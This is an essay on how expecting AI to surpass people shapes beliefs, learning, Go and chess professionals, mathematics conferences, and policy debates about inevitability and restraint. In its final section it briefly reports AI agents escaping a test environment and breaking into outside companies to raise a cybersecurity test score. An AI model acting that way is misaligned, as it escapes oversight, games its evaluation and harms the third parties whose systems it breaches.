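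They then paid 911 other participants to predict ChatGPT's answers accurately. The average prediction was excellent, at 80%. But participants expected ChatGPT to do better on questions that are easy for people and worse on hard ones, so their predictions for individual questions explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance. In a separate group of 222, predictions about a randomly chosen person explained 39%.

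After participants saw one of ChatGPT's answers, they changed their predictions in the pattern shown in the table. If the question was hard, they changed their predictions more after a success and less after a failure.

Dreyfuss and Raux also model a firm that reasons like this. It has easy and hard tasks, and AI may be better than its workers at only one kind. The firm assumes that AI good enough for one kind must be good enough for the other, so it never settles on using AI for just one, even when that would be most profitable. It adopts AI too late and then uses it for too many tasks. Real firms can test AI on each task separately, which should reduce these mistakes.

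The experiment covered one 2024 program and one school subject. But Kelly and colleagues' 2026 benchmark suggests that the mismatch persists, since models that do advanced mathematics still miscount coffee mugs. People who hear about the Navier–Stokes proof may therefore trust AI too much with simple visual tasks, while those who first see it miscount the mugs may not believe it could prove anything. People could disagree sharply about whether machines are surpassing them just because they have seen different examples.

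### Whether people still want to learn

If people expect machines to surpass them at a skill, they may lose interest in learning it. No randomised study with published results seems to have tested this directly. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment that comes close. They planned to show each of 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics video. They also planned to ask about policy and record whether participants signed up for an offer to improve their skills.

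The experiment was due to run in June 2026, and its registry entry contains no results. With about 500 people for each video, it has a good chance of detecting a 9-percentage-point difference in sign-ups if about half accept, but would often miss a 5-point difference. The videos are about the economic effects of technology, so even a clear result wouldn't show what happens when people expect AI to outdo them at a skill they care about.

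The correlational evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which employees who felt threatened by AI were more willing to train. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* reports that journalism and communication students who compared their abilities with AI's were more motivated to learn AI skills. In interviews, students said AI's work exposed gaps in their own, but they often acted on those gaps only when a course or deadline required it. *Validating the AIM–N* found that students who used AI heavily were more likely to think their coursework was pointless. They didn't value learning any less, though, which suggests that they objected to particular assignments.

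This evidence doesn't show what effect the expectation has, because ambitious students may both compare themselves with AI and study harder. It also doesn't separate learning to use AI from learning to work without it. A translator who expects to be surpassed might take a course in AI tools and stop learning a fourth language, which would count as more motivation in one survey and less in another.

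People may also change which abilities they value. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, reports three experiments with 920 participants in which people rated agency as less important to being human when robots seemed to have more of it. Researchers on a project at Hong Kong Baptist University propose that AI's similarity to people and its superiority over them are different threats. Similarity would mainly cause discomfort, while superiority would motivate people to excel at something else. This is still a hypothesis, and the experience of Go players is probably a better guide to it than another questionnaire.

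Honesty is one of the few kinds of behaviour that researchers have measured after changing what people expect of AI. *Anticipating AI Revolution* tested it in two cities in the Democratic Republic of Congo by telling some participants about AI's revolutionary capabilities, then paying all participants for the favourable coin flips they reported. Those who had heard about AI reported more wins, presumably because more of them lied. The researchers argued that the prospect of upheaval loosens people's moral standards, but their measure of moral standards didn't account for the effect. The samples had only 105 and 180 participants, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

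### When the outcome seems settled

Researchers have changed perceived threat more reliably than acceptance or policy views, using adverts, stories and the wording of forecasts. All of these studies measured threat soon after the message, so nobody knows how long the change lasts, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Policy views were harder to change. News of election deception shifted them, and a change of wording shifted views on AI research funding, but giving participants a date for mass job loss did not. Acceptance varies so much by task that a single average means little.

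None of these experiments varied whether people believed the outcome was inevitable. Menon and Zhang changed the predicted date but not whether anyone could prevent the outcome. Adverts and stories can make AI seem powerful without addressing whether laws could restrain it. A person who expects the outcome by 2030 unless governments act might campaign for new laws, while someone who expects it by 2030 whatever governments do might not bother. An experiment that changes only the date can't distinguish between these two people.

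The nearest substitute is an experiment on people who believe that an AI has already predicted their choice. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The AI has already made its prediction, so the contents can't change, and taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains.

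With the AI, 41 of 100 participants took only box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided its contents. In a second study with 601 people, the figures were 42–45% with the AI and 15% with a random process. The AI was fictional, but participants gave up a guaranteed dollar because they thought their decision was, in some sense, already known.

Confidence in the AI's predictions can't fully explain this choice. If people treat their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and the AI is right with probability q, they can expect 3q dollars from taking only box B and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from taking both. Taking only box B pays more on average only if q is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study thought the AI was right about 62% of the time on average, and at that accuracy the expected payoff is $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for both. Those who gave up the dollar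 also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than the others did.

The effect persisted despite repeated failure. In another study, the AI predicted in all five rounds that participants would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% still took only box B, twice the share in the earlier random condition. Belief in free will or determinism made no difference to people's choices in the first two studies.

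Predictions by AI also had no more effect than those by human experts. In Naito and Shirado's everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, people gave up the sure gain in 27% of cases after a prediction by AI, 37% after one by a human expert and 11% with no prediction. If the result carries over to politics, an expert who calls superintelligence inevitable might discourage people from trying to prevent it. That is a big extrapolation, though, because the contents of the box were fixed before anyone chose, whereas a law passed next year can still affect which systems companies build.

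A direct test would give everyone the same forecast of what AI will be able to do and when. Half would also read that nothing can stop these advances, and half that governments could. Everyone would then say whether they support limits on AI. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45%, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. They would also need to check that the first group had come to believe the outcome was inevitable.

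## How players and mathematicians responded to being surpassed

Machines surpassed professional chess and Go players years ago, and some mathematicians have had a similar experience for the past few months. How these groups responded is better evidence than questionnaire answers given a few minutes after reading a headline. But there is no control group, and streaming, the pandemic and much else also changed their lives in the same years.

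### Better moves in professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the program KataGo picked its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player chose. The quality of the human move is

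Q = 100 − (W_AI − W_human)

where W_AI and W_human are those two chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the quality is 97.

The average quality of Go players' moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and superhuman programs became publicly available the next year. The estimates adjust for who was playing, so an influx of talented newcomers can't explain the rise.

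Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. If a game's first nine moves match some earlier game but its first ten match none, the tenth is that game's new move. New moves tend to come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 they suddenly came earlier. The table compares the quality of moves with that of familiar moves before AI, in percentage points of winning chance.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
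|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| The game's first new move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to be worse than other moves and are now nearly as good. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved people's play partly by encouraging them to try new things. The table is weak evidence for this, because only one of the 60 moves in each game is the first new one. Its extra improvement of about 0.5 points adds less than 0.01 to the game's average, compared with a general rise of 0.60. Novelty may also have improved the moves that followed, but these figures don't measure that.

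Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 moves from 24,973 major Go games between 2015 and 2019. Professionals can't use AI during a match, so the researchers attribute any improvement to what players had learned beforehand. Before a superhuman program became freely available in 2017, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the AI's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a fall of roughly 30%. Players made fewer large mistakes and improved most early in the game. The gains were larger for younger players and for weaker professionals.

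These gains are easy to exaggerate. The essayist Karlsson wrote that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players had been before AI, then corrected the claim because the lines on the graph showed uncertainty about the average, not the range among players.

Gains in winning chance can be roughly converted into points on the final score. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale reports that a home computer gives White a 44% chance of winning when White gets 6.5 points for moving second, and 60% when White gets 7.5. One point on the final score is therefore worth about 16 percentage points of winning chance early in the game. Gaining 0.6 percentage points on each of 30 moves adds up to 18, or slightly more than one point on the final score.

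### Whether players understood or memorised

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had achieved all this by memorising the AI's moves. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest had improved too. They also found better play in moves 21 to 50, which they examined because about 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. Players also improved at answering opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the pre-2016 record, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as novel, and found that the rise in novelty hardly changed.

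tuesdaybornwhale argues that these tests misunderstand how people memorise Go. A chess player memorises positions of the whole board, but a Go player memorises sequences for one corner or side, and early in the game these barely affect each other. A combination of familiar sequences can therefore be new to the record while each player is still on autopilot. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own games, the position was new by move 7, but at move 36 neither player had yet made a move they hadn't memorised in its local setting. KataGo also often rates ten or more early moves as almost equal, and professionals know many of them, so a move that differs from its first choice may still be a memorised one.

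This criticism seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument that players did more than memorise. But it doesn't prove that they only memorised, since players who understood the new corner sequences well could have produced the same figures.

The later part of the game is a better test because nobody can memorise it. A full game lasts around 240 moves, and earlier work by some of the same researchers found improvement only up to move 60. tuesdaybornwhale concludes that professionals haven't improved where games are usually decided, but the measure is less sensitive late in the game. When a player's chance of winning has fallen to 10%, even a terrible move can't lower it by 15 percentage points, and a better move barely changes it. Measuring mistakes in points on the final score would show more clearly whether later play has improved. The evidence so far shows that professionals play the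 opening better, but it's unclear whether they play the rest of the game better.

Some people who study with AI also doubt that they understand it. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (MIT Technology Review, February 2026), Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind AI moves. One player describes learning from AI as developing a gut feeling rather than reasoning through each move. Still, people may be able to learn more from AI than a gut feeling. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters with puzzles.

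### Lee Sedol's retirement and the players who stayed

Lee Sedol's first reaction to losing to AlphaGo in 2016 was that he had to study more. He retired in 2019, when programs stronger than AlphaGo were available to anyone with a good computer. A Yonhap news agency interview from that year, listed in Gwern's *‘AlphaGo’ directory*, is headlined "Go Master Lee Says He Quits—Unable to Win over AI Go Players".

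Lee kept playing against AI after he retired. Kim, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, reports that Lee said in March 2026 that he had lost even with a two-stone handicap, which lets the weaker player start with two stones on the board. He barely won when the AI had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. Jang (2026), in South Korea's *Financial News*, reports that in September Lee described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, as the difference between heaven and earth. Lee, the best-known person to quit over AI, also said Go had shown that people's ability rises quickly when they understand and learn from AI.

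In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, losing the first and winning the next two (Kwon, 2026, *Segye Ilbo*). He won the second game with a two-stone handicap, after 290 moves and nearly five hours (Cheon, 2026, *Segye Ilbo*). He told Kim (2026), of the *Busan Ilbo*, that he hadn't beaten AI but was sure he had narrowed the gap. For him, success depended on how large a head start a person needed, whereas in 2016 the question had been whether a person could win at all.

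MIT Technology Review's report also describes drawbacks to the change. AI Productivity's summary of it, *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, says that professionals now train by copying AI's recommended moves as closely as possible instead of developing their own philosophy, and that their openings have converged. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive, and that Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's choices more than 37% of the time.

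That 37% is weak evidence of copying. In Shin and colleagues' data, about 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's first choice, and most of those games were played before KataGo existed. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, but strong players evidently agree with a strong program fairly often without having studied it.

The complaint about uniform openings and the measured rise in novelty could both be true, although they also seem to contradict each other. Professionals may have abandoned centuries-old openings and then settled on the same replacements. The novelty data end in 2021, so they would miss any convergence after that. Professionals may also combine a small set of AI-approved corner sequences in ways nobody has recorded before, which would count as novel but look much the same to a fan.

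AI seems to have helped most where good teachers were scarce. MIT Technology Review credits it with greatly improving training for female players, who have long been underdogs in Go. Griffin (2026) reports in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* that in 2022 Choi Jeong, then the top female player, became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. One player's success can't show that AI was the cause, but it fits evidence from chess. Choi and colleagues describe a study of chess computers, which reached Western Europe in 1977 but the Soviet Union only in 1989. Weaker players with few training partners benefited, even though the computers were still worse than the best human players.

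### A larger audience for chess

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the number of people who play and watch chess has since grown greatly. Chess.com, which opened in 2007, announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members. That figure overstates the number of players, since many accounts must be inactive, but nothing suggests that people gave up chess because computers were better at it.

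Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, studied how chess changed, using 271 hours of commentary on world championship matches and qualifying tournaments between 2013 and 2024. The 2013 commentators worked without an engine, so any viewer with a computer could see when they were wrong. From 2014, broadcasts showed the engine's evaluation in a bar beside the board, which became standard. Tournaments became easier to watch because viewers who couldn't follow a grandmaster's reasoning could see a mistake the moment it happened. Organisers also added faster games, heart-rate monitors and a booth where players could confess their worries mid-game.

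The engine's superiority therefore helped to enlarge the audience for chess, but so did video streaming, the lockdowns of 2020 and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*.

Professionals lost authority at the same time. When commentators praise a move that engines rate poorly, they now call it good "practically speaking" or "from a human point of view". Rival schools of thought about how to play have become mostly irrelevant because everyone consults the same engines. Players memorise so much computer analysis that they sometimes don't understand their own preparation, and go wrong soon after the opponent does something unexpected. Anicker cites a study which found that elite players had become *less* precise in recent years, and suggests they were deliberately choosing inferior moves to escape their opponents' preparation. AI made professional openings more accurate in Go, but in chess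 it may also have made accuracy less useful for beating a well-prepared human.

The rewards also changed, and some professionals now earn more from streaming than from tournaments. One elite player said in 2024 that he wouldn't play in the qualifying event for the world championship if he couldn't make videos about his games. This gives some support to a hypothesis from researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University, who expect superior machines to push people towards excelling at something else. Go professionals fit the hypothesis less well, because most seem to have responded by studying the same skill harder.

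Not everybody thinks the purpose of playing has changed. A top chess player, quoted in a comment on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, wrote, "The goal of playing chess is to win chess games." On this view, engines are another way to win, and players don't owe their audience originality.

### Cheating without a prize

Anyone with a phone can now get better moves than the world champion's, so online games depend on trust and detecting cheating. Chess sites automatically look for suspicious play and punish the people they catch. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026), an essay by a Go teacher (apparently tuesdaybornwhale), describes a much weaker system in Go, where organisers rarely punish anyone because accusations are hard to prove and cause bitter disputes.

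The essay's most useful evidence comes from an online Go school that opened a practice league in 2020. The league had no ratings or prizes, so students gained nothing obvious by cheating. Even so, their teacher estimates that about half used AI in at least one game and one in ten used it habitually. In interviews, students mostly cited curiosity and laziness, saying they got stuck on a difficult move when the program was already running on a second screen. Others wanted to avoid looking incompetent.

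Many of these students believed they were still making their own decisions and learning from them. The teacher thinks they were wrong, since people who see the AI's move tend to play it and then find it obvious. This is one teacher's account of one school, and it does not measure how much the students learned. But it points to a problem that statistics about professionals would not show. Professionals eventually have to play without help, so they discover what they have failed to learn, while casual players may never do so.

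When important online tournaments began requiring players to sit in front of a camera, cheating nearly disappeared, although a determined cheat could easily have got round the rule.

### What theorists now ask of each other

Theoretical computer scientists, who prove theorems about computation, are also using cameras. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences where the field publishes its most important work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The organisers feared a flood of submissions, many mediocre, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions.

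For the 2027 conference, each person may be an author of at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. All authors must be human, but they may use AI if they disclose any substantial use, and reviewers may use it too. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. AI may help with the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human presenter. They also allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

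In principle, then, STOC could reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its author couldn't explain it. That rule would have been strange when finding the proof was the hard part. But the rules also have a practical purpose, because making a video takes time, which discourages people from submitting papers in bulk. So they aren't proof that theorists now value explanation more than results.

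STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list shows 1,665, roughly double the earlier number despite the new limits. The count doesn't show how many papers AI wrote or how good they are. STOC also reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

Theorists also face a hiring problem, because universities have long judged young researchers by their papers. A paper is weaker evidence of its author's ability if AI could have written most of it. A hiring committee might, for example, count only a few of each candidate's recent papers and ask the candidate to explain them. If it still counted every older paper, it would favour people who had time to publish before AI became so capable over those who started a doctorate in 2026.

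Researchers disagree about what their work is for. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. If he was right, a proof that nobody understands leaves most of the job undone, and AI gives mathematicians more to do. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) puts more weight on results. Feige says that AI speeds up research and improves its results, that works done almost entirely by AI and as good as papers at major conferences are becoming more frequent, and that conferences and journals should therefore reconsider their roles.

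The field hasn't settled the matter. After a November meeting at FOCS, another leading theory conference, *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asked researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain priorities, including selecting the best work, spreading understanding and introducing young researchers to the field. The survey is open until January 2027.

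### Why games may be a poor guide to jobs

In all three fields, most people seem to have carried on, and many changed what they value. The chess world now puts more emphasis on drama, some Go professionals try to narrow the gap with AI even though they can't close it, and mathematicians have begun to demand explanations along with proofs. Some people do leave, as Lee did when he retired. Others may have left without giving an interview, and studies of professional moves include only people who still play.

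Chess players could adapt because people want to watch humans play. The annual computer chess championship features far better chess than any human event, yet *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* puts the championship's live audience at no more than a few hundred. Anicker distinguishes activities where people value human participation for its own sake, such as sport, art and friendship, from those where the result matters most, such as radiology. Humans can keep a central place in the first kind after machines surpass them, but few patients would accept a less accurate diagnosis so that a doctor could stay involved.

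Employers mostly resemble those patients. A company that needs a washing machine manual in Polish has no interest in watching a translator struggle with it. If a machine translates it better for less money, the translator can't recover the income by making the work more dramatic. Learning from the machine, as Go professionals did, only helps if somebody still wants to pay a person.

The experience of Go may apply better to work that people can't or won't leave to a machine. Choi and colleagues suggest criminal sentencing and ethical decisions about organ transplants, where a person has to take responsibility. A judge who studied an AI's reasoning might make better decisions alone, much as Go professionals improved their openings. But courts can't measure how bad a sentence is the way a Go program can measure a mistake, by how much it lowers the chance of winning.

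Mathematics falls somewhere between chess and translation. A chess player who consults an engine during a game is cheating, while STOC lets authors use AI if they disclose it. A proof is worth having whoever finds it. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach and train students, which may protect them for a while. But a company that only needs a faster algorithm has no reason to care whether anyone understands why it works, unless it fails and needs repair.

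## How belief in inevitability enters policy

Go players and mathematicians had to adjust after machines had passed them. Governments can act while AI surpassing humans is still a forecast, but officials who think nobody can prevent it have little reason to try. Most of the evidence on whether officials think this way comes from hearings, plans, letters and essays. These are good evidence of the arguments people use in public, but weaker evidence of why they decide as they do.

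### What senators said about a pause

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 15 hours of testimony using thematic analysis, labelling short passages and grouping them into recurring ideas. By Leach's count, ten of the sixteen participants came from the technology industry, though Leach also puts the number of witnesses at 21.

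Three ideas recurred: AI would bring enormous benefits, its development was inevitable, and American companies had to lead it. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". OpenAI's Sam Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. His comparison left out the option of not building it.

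Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Yet he said of the proposal to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush, with everybody after the gold and hardly anyone enforcing the law. Two of the experts who had called for a six-month pause, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing.

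Leach argues that senators picked up the idea of inevitability from industry and used it to rule out a slowdown without examining one. The quotations support this only in part. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal doubted a pause because of how he expected companies to behave without rules, which is a prediction about politics more than about technology. Two months later, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models. He evidently thought a pause was unrealistic but didn't conclude that government was powerless.

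Leach also doesn't report how often each idea came up, or whether senators who never called AI inevitable wanted stricter limits. The study shows that influential people used the inevitability argument, but not how much it changed what they proposed.

Leach points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. Both claims could be true if the witnesses meant that somebody in the world would build AI whatever Congress did, but that American companies could easily lose their lead. This argument depends on what other countries will do, which participants in the hearings mostly took for granted.

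### A century of inevitable futures

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief in inevitability to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said that a technological singularity was inevitable, though nobody could yet predict how it would come about. Ten years later, he gave three reasons to expect it: technology was accelerating, intelligent machines would design better ones, and people would do anything to gain an advantage over their rivals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but argued that a new one always replaces it, so overall progress stays exponential.

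Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will certainly transform society from those who think it probably will. The first group has to assume that intelligence doesn't require biology, that long historical trends will continue and that progress will remain exponential. Fisher and Severini think such certainty rests more on faith than on science. Sceptics have also trusted curves too much. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90% in the United States.

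Machines have achieved a great deal since Fisher and Severini wrote, and it now takes less faith to believe that they could surpass people at most mental work. But this progress is only limited evidence about what people will choose to do. A theorem prover's success, for example, can't show that governments would be unable to stop the training of its successor.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one text from each of three groups and find deterministic thinking in all three, though the groups agree on little else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence will wipe out humanity unless governments stop it. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that technology and free markets will bring abundance. The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

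It is a stretch to call all three deterministic. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, which would be pointless if disaster were inevitable. Warning that something will happen *unless* people act is close to the opposite of believing it is inevitable.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". These views are consistent if powerful AI is certain to arrive and only its outcome is open, but a reader could ask why believing in its certain arrival isn't self-fulfilling too.

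Government documents use similar language. In a 2022 study cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. France and Germany nonetheless helped to pass the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and restricts others. Governments can therefore treat AI's arrival as certain and still regulate it, although this view may direct their attention to how people use AI and away from whether companies should build more powerful systems.

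### China's plan after AlphaGo

China is the most commonly cited example of a government that acted because machines had surpassed people. Its State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and two months after it beat Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The government aimed to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

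The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the claim that AlphaGo prompted this effort. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957 and pushed it into the space race. *The New York Times* had reported a similar comparison in 2017 from professors who advised the Chinese government.

AI was already a priority for the Chinese government. In July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the State Council included it among eleven areas in its "Internet Plus" policy. The White House published a strategy for AI research in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to write one. AlphaGo probably made an existing policy more urgent and easier to justify. The timing is consistent with AlphaGo having caused the 2017 plan, but a historian would need drafts or minutes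 from before and after the match to show that it did.

Even if AlphaGo was decisive, officials may have worried more that a foreign company had built it than that a machine had beaten a person. The plan was a response to a rival's lead. It also called for laws, ethical rules and safety assessment, so its drafters did not consider AI beyond the state's control. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that Chinese policy treats AI as indispensable to social stability and economic modernisation, and governs it through central planning.

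### How a forecast can make itself true

A belief about the future can cause what it predicts. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) applies the sociologist Robert Merton's account of a bank run to AI. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and their withdrawals make it fail. The belief was false at first, but an observer who arrived later would think the customers had been right.

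Something similar could happen between two countries each deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system. Suppose each country values building at 0 whatever the other does, abstaining at 4 if the other also abstains, and abstaining at −6 if the other builds.

| | The other abstains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 4 | −6 |
| Build | 0 | 0 |

If a country thinks the other will build with probability p, it can expect this from abstaining:

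4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

This is better than 0 only if p is below 40%. If each country puts the chance at 30%, both expect to gain 1 by abstaining, so neither builds. If a respected expert then convinces both that the chance is 60%, each expects to lose 2 by abstaining, so both build. The expert looks vindicated, and each country has given up the 4 points it could have had.

The American atomic bomb is a partial historical parallel. The United States and Britain began work on it largely because they feared Germany was building one. By late 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued.

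Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a different game, in which building is better whatever the other side does. The example above becomes a prisoner's dilemma if building alone scores 7 instead of 0, because 7 is more than the 4 from mutual restraint. Forecasts then make no difference to the result, which only penalties or rewards can change. The two games differ in whether anyone could safely benefit from winning, so a government will score building alone at 7 if it expects to control the system and at 0 if it expects to lose control.

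The example also leaves out most of what diplomats work on, such as inspections and treaties. Inspections could reveal that the other side is building in time for a country that had abstained to restart. If this cut the country's loss from 6 to 1, abstaining would be the better choice as long as p was below 80%, and the expert's forecast of 60% would no longer start a race. A treaty that took 3 points from any country that builds would, on its own, raise the limit from 40% to 70%.

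Countries are also unequal. One with a long lead may lose only 2 by abstaining while its rival builds, so it would abstain even if the rival were 60% likely to build, whereas a country in the original position would build. More rivals make restraint harder. With five rivals, each 90% likely to abstain, the chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, just above the original limit. Real governments can also slow down instead of stopping, and they can change their minds.

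The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured what officials in Washington or Beijing believe about each other. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. That is plausible, but they infer it from the incentives and don't test it. Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which forecasts of job loss didn't change policy views, doesn't test it either, because it varied the date in the forecasts and not what a rival was expected to do.

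Official language can make a rival government more likely to expect a race. For example, the full title of the United States federal government's *AI Action Plan* (2025) begins "Winning the Race". A Chinese official who reads that title has good reason to think the United States is more likely to race.

### The case for expecting to be surpassed

Governments that refuse to believe in superhuman AI may fail to prepare for it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. A law can easily take four years to draft, pass and enforce, so legislators who respond only to present abilities will regulate systems that nobody uses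 any more.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire adds that delay can lead to worse rules. Pressure builds while politicians do nothing, and they then react hastily to a crisis, perhaps with laws that harm American competitiveness without protecting anyone. McGuire considers both the near-absence of federal regulation and a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable.

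People who believe they can't stop a development can still prepare for its harms, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that the institute accepts increasingly powerful models as inevitable, yet it studies catastrophic risks, misuse and bias in them.

This is a good argument for taking forecasts seriously, but it supports only part of what people use inevitability to justify. A government can prepare for superhuman AI because it is likely, and still think it could be delayed. If the government is certain that superhuman AI will come, it may prepare without asking whose decisions are bringing it about.

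### Technologies that people held back

People do not always build whatever they can, as historical examples of restraint show. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares inventing a technology to opening a door. People then decide whether to go through.

| Technology | What happened | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. | A bomb earns its owner no money |
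| Gene splicing | Biologists halted some experiments in 1974, agreed on precautions in 1975 and then resumed | Few laboratories and little investment at the time |
| Biological weapons | A treaty banned them from 1975, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme | Armies found them hard to use |
| Gene-edited babies | A Chinese scientist announced the first in 2018 and went to prison | Little military or commercial advantage |

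Nuclear weapons are the closest match in one respect, because enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find, and training the most capable AI models takes large data centres. But a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and some companies publish theirs. Limits on AI would therefore have to apply before or during training, whereas inspectors working under a nuclear treaty can also track the material after it is produced.

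The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet programme fits what the two-country example predicts when one side abstains and can't check on the other. The pause in gene splicing is more encouraging. The scientists who knew most about the risk asked for it, and it ended once they had agreed on how to work safely. Money is the obvious obstacle to a similar pause in AI. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

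These cases are also not a fair sample. People remember technologies that spread, and little record remains of those their inventors quietly abandoned, so technology probably looks harder to stop than it is. Still, none of the four cases involved both large profits and a large military advantage, as AI does. They support a temporary pause or a ban on particular uses more than a permanent halt.

### Proposals to set the pace in 2026

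By the summer of 2026, some of the strongest calls for restraint were coming from inside the industry. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

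The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed a week later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. In effect, they were asking for the inspections and agreements that make restraint worthwhile in the two-country example.

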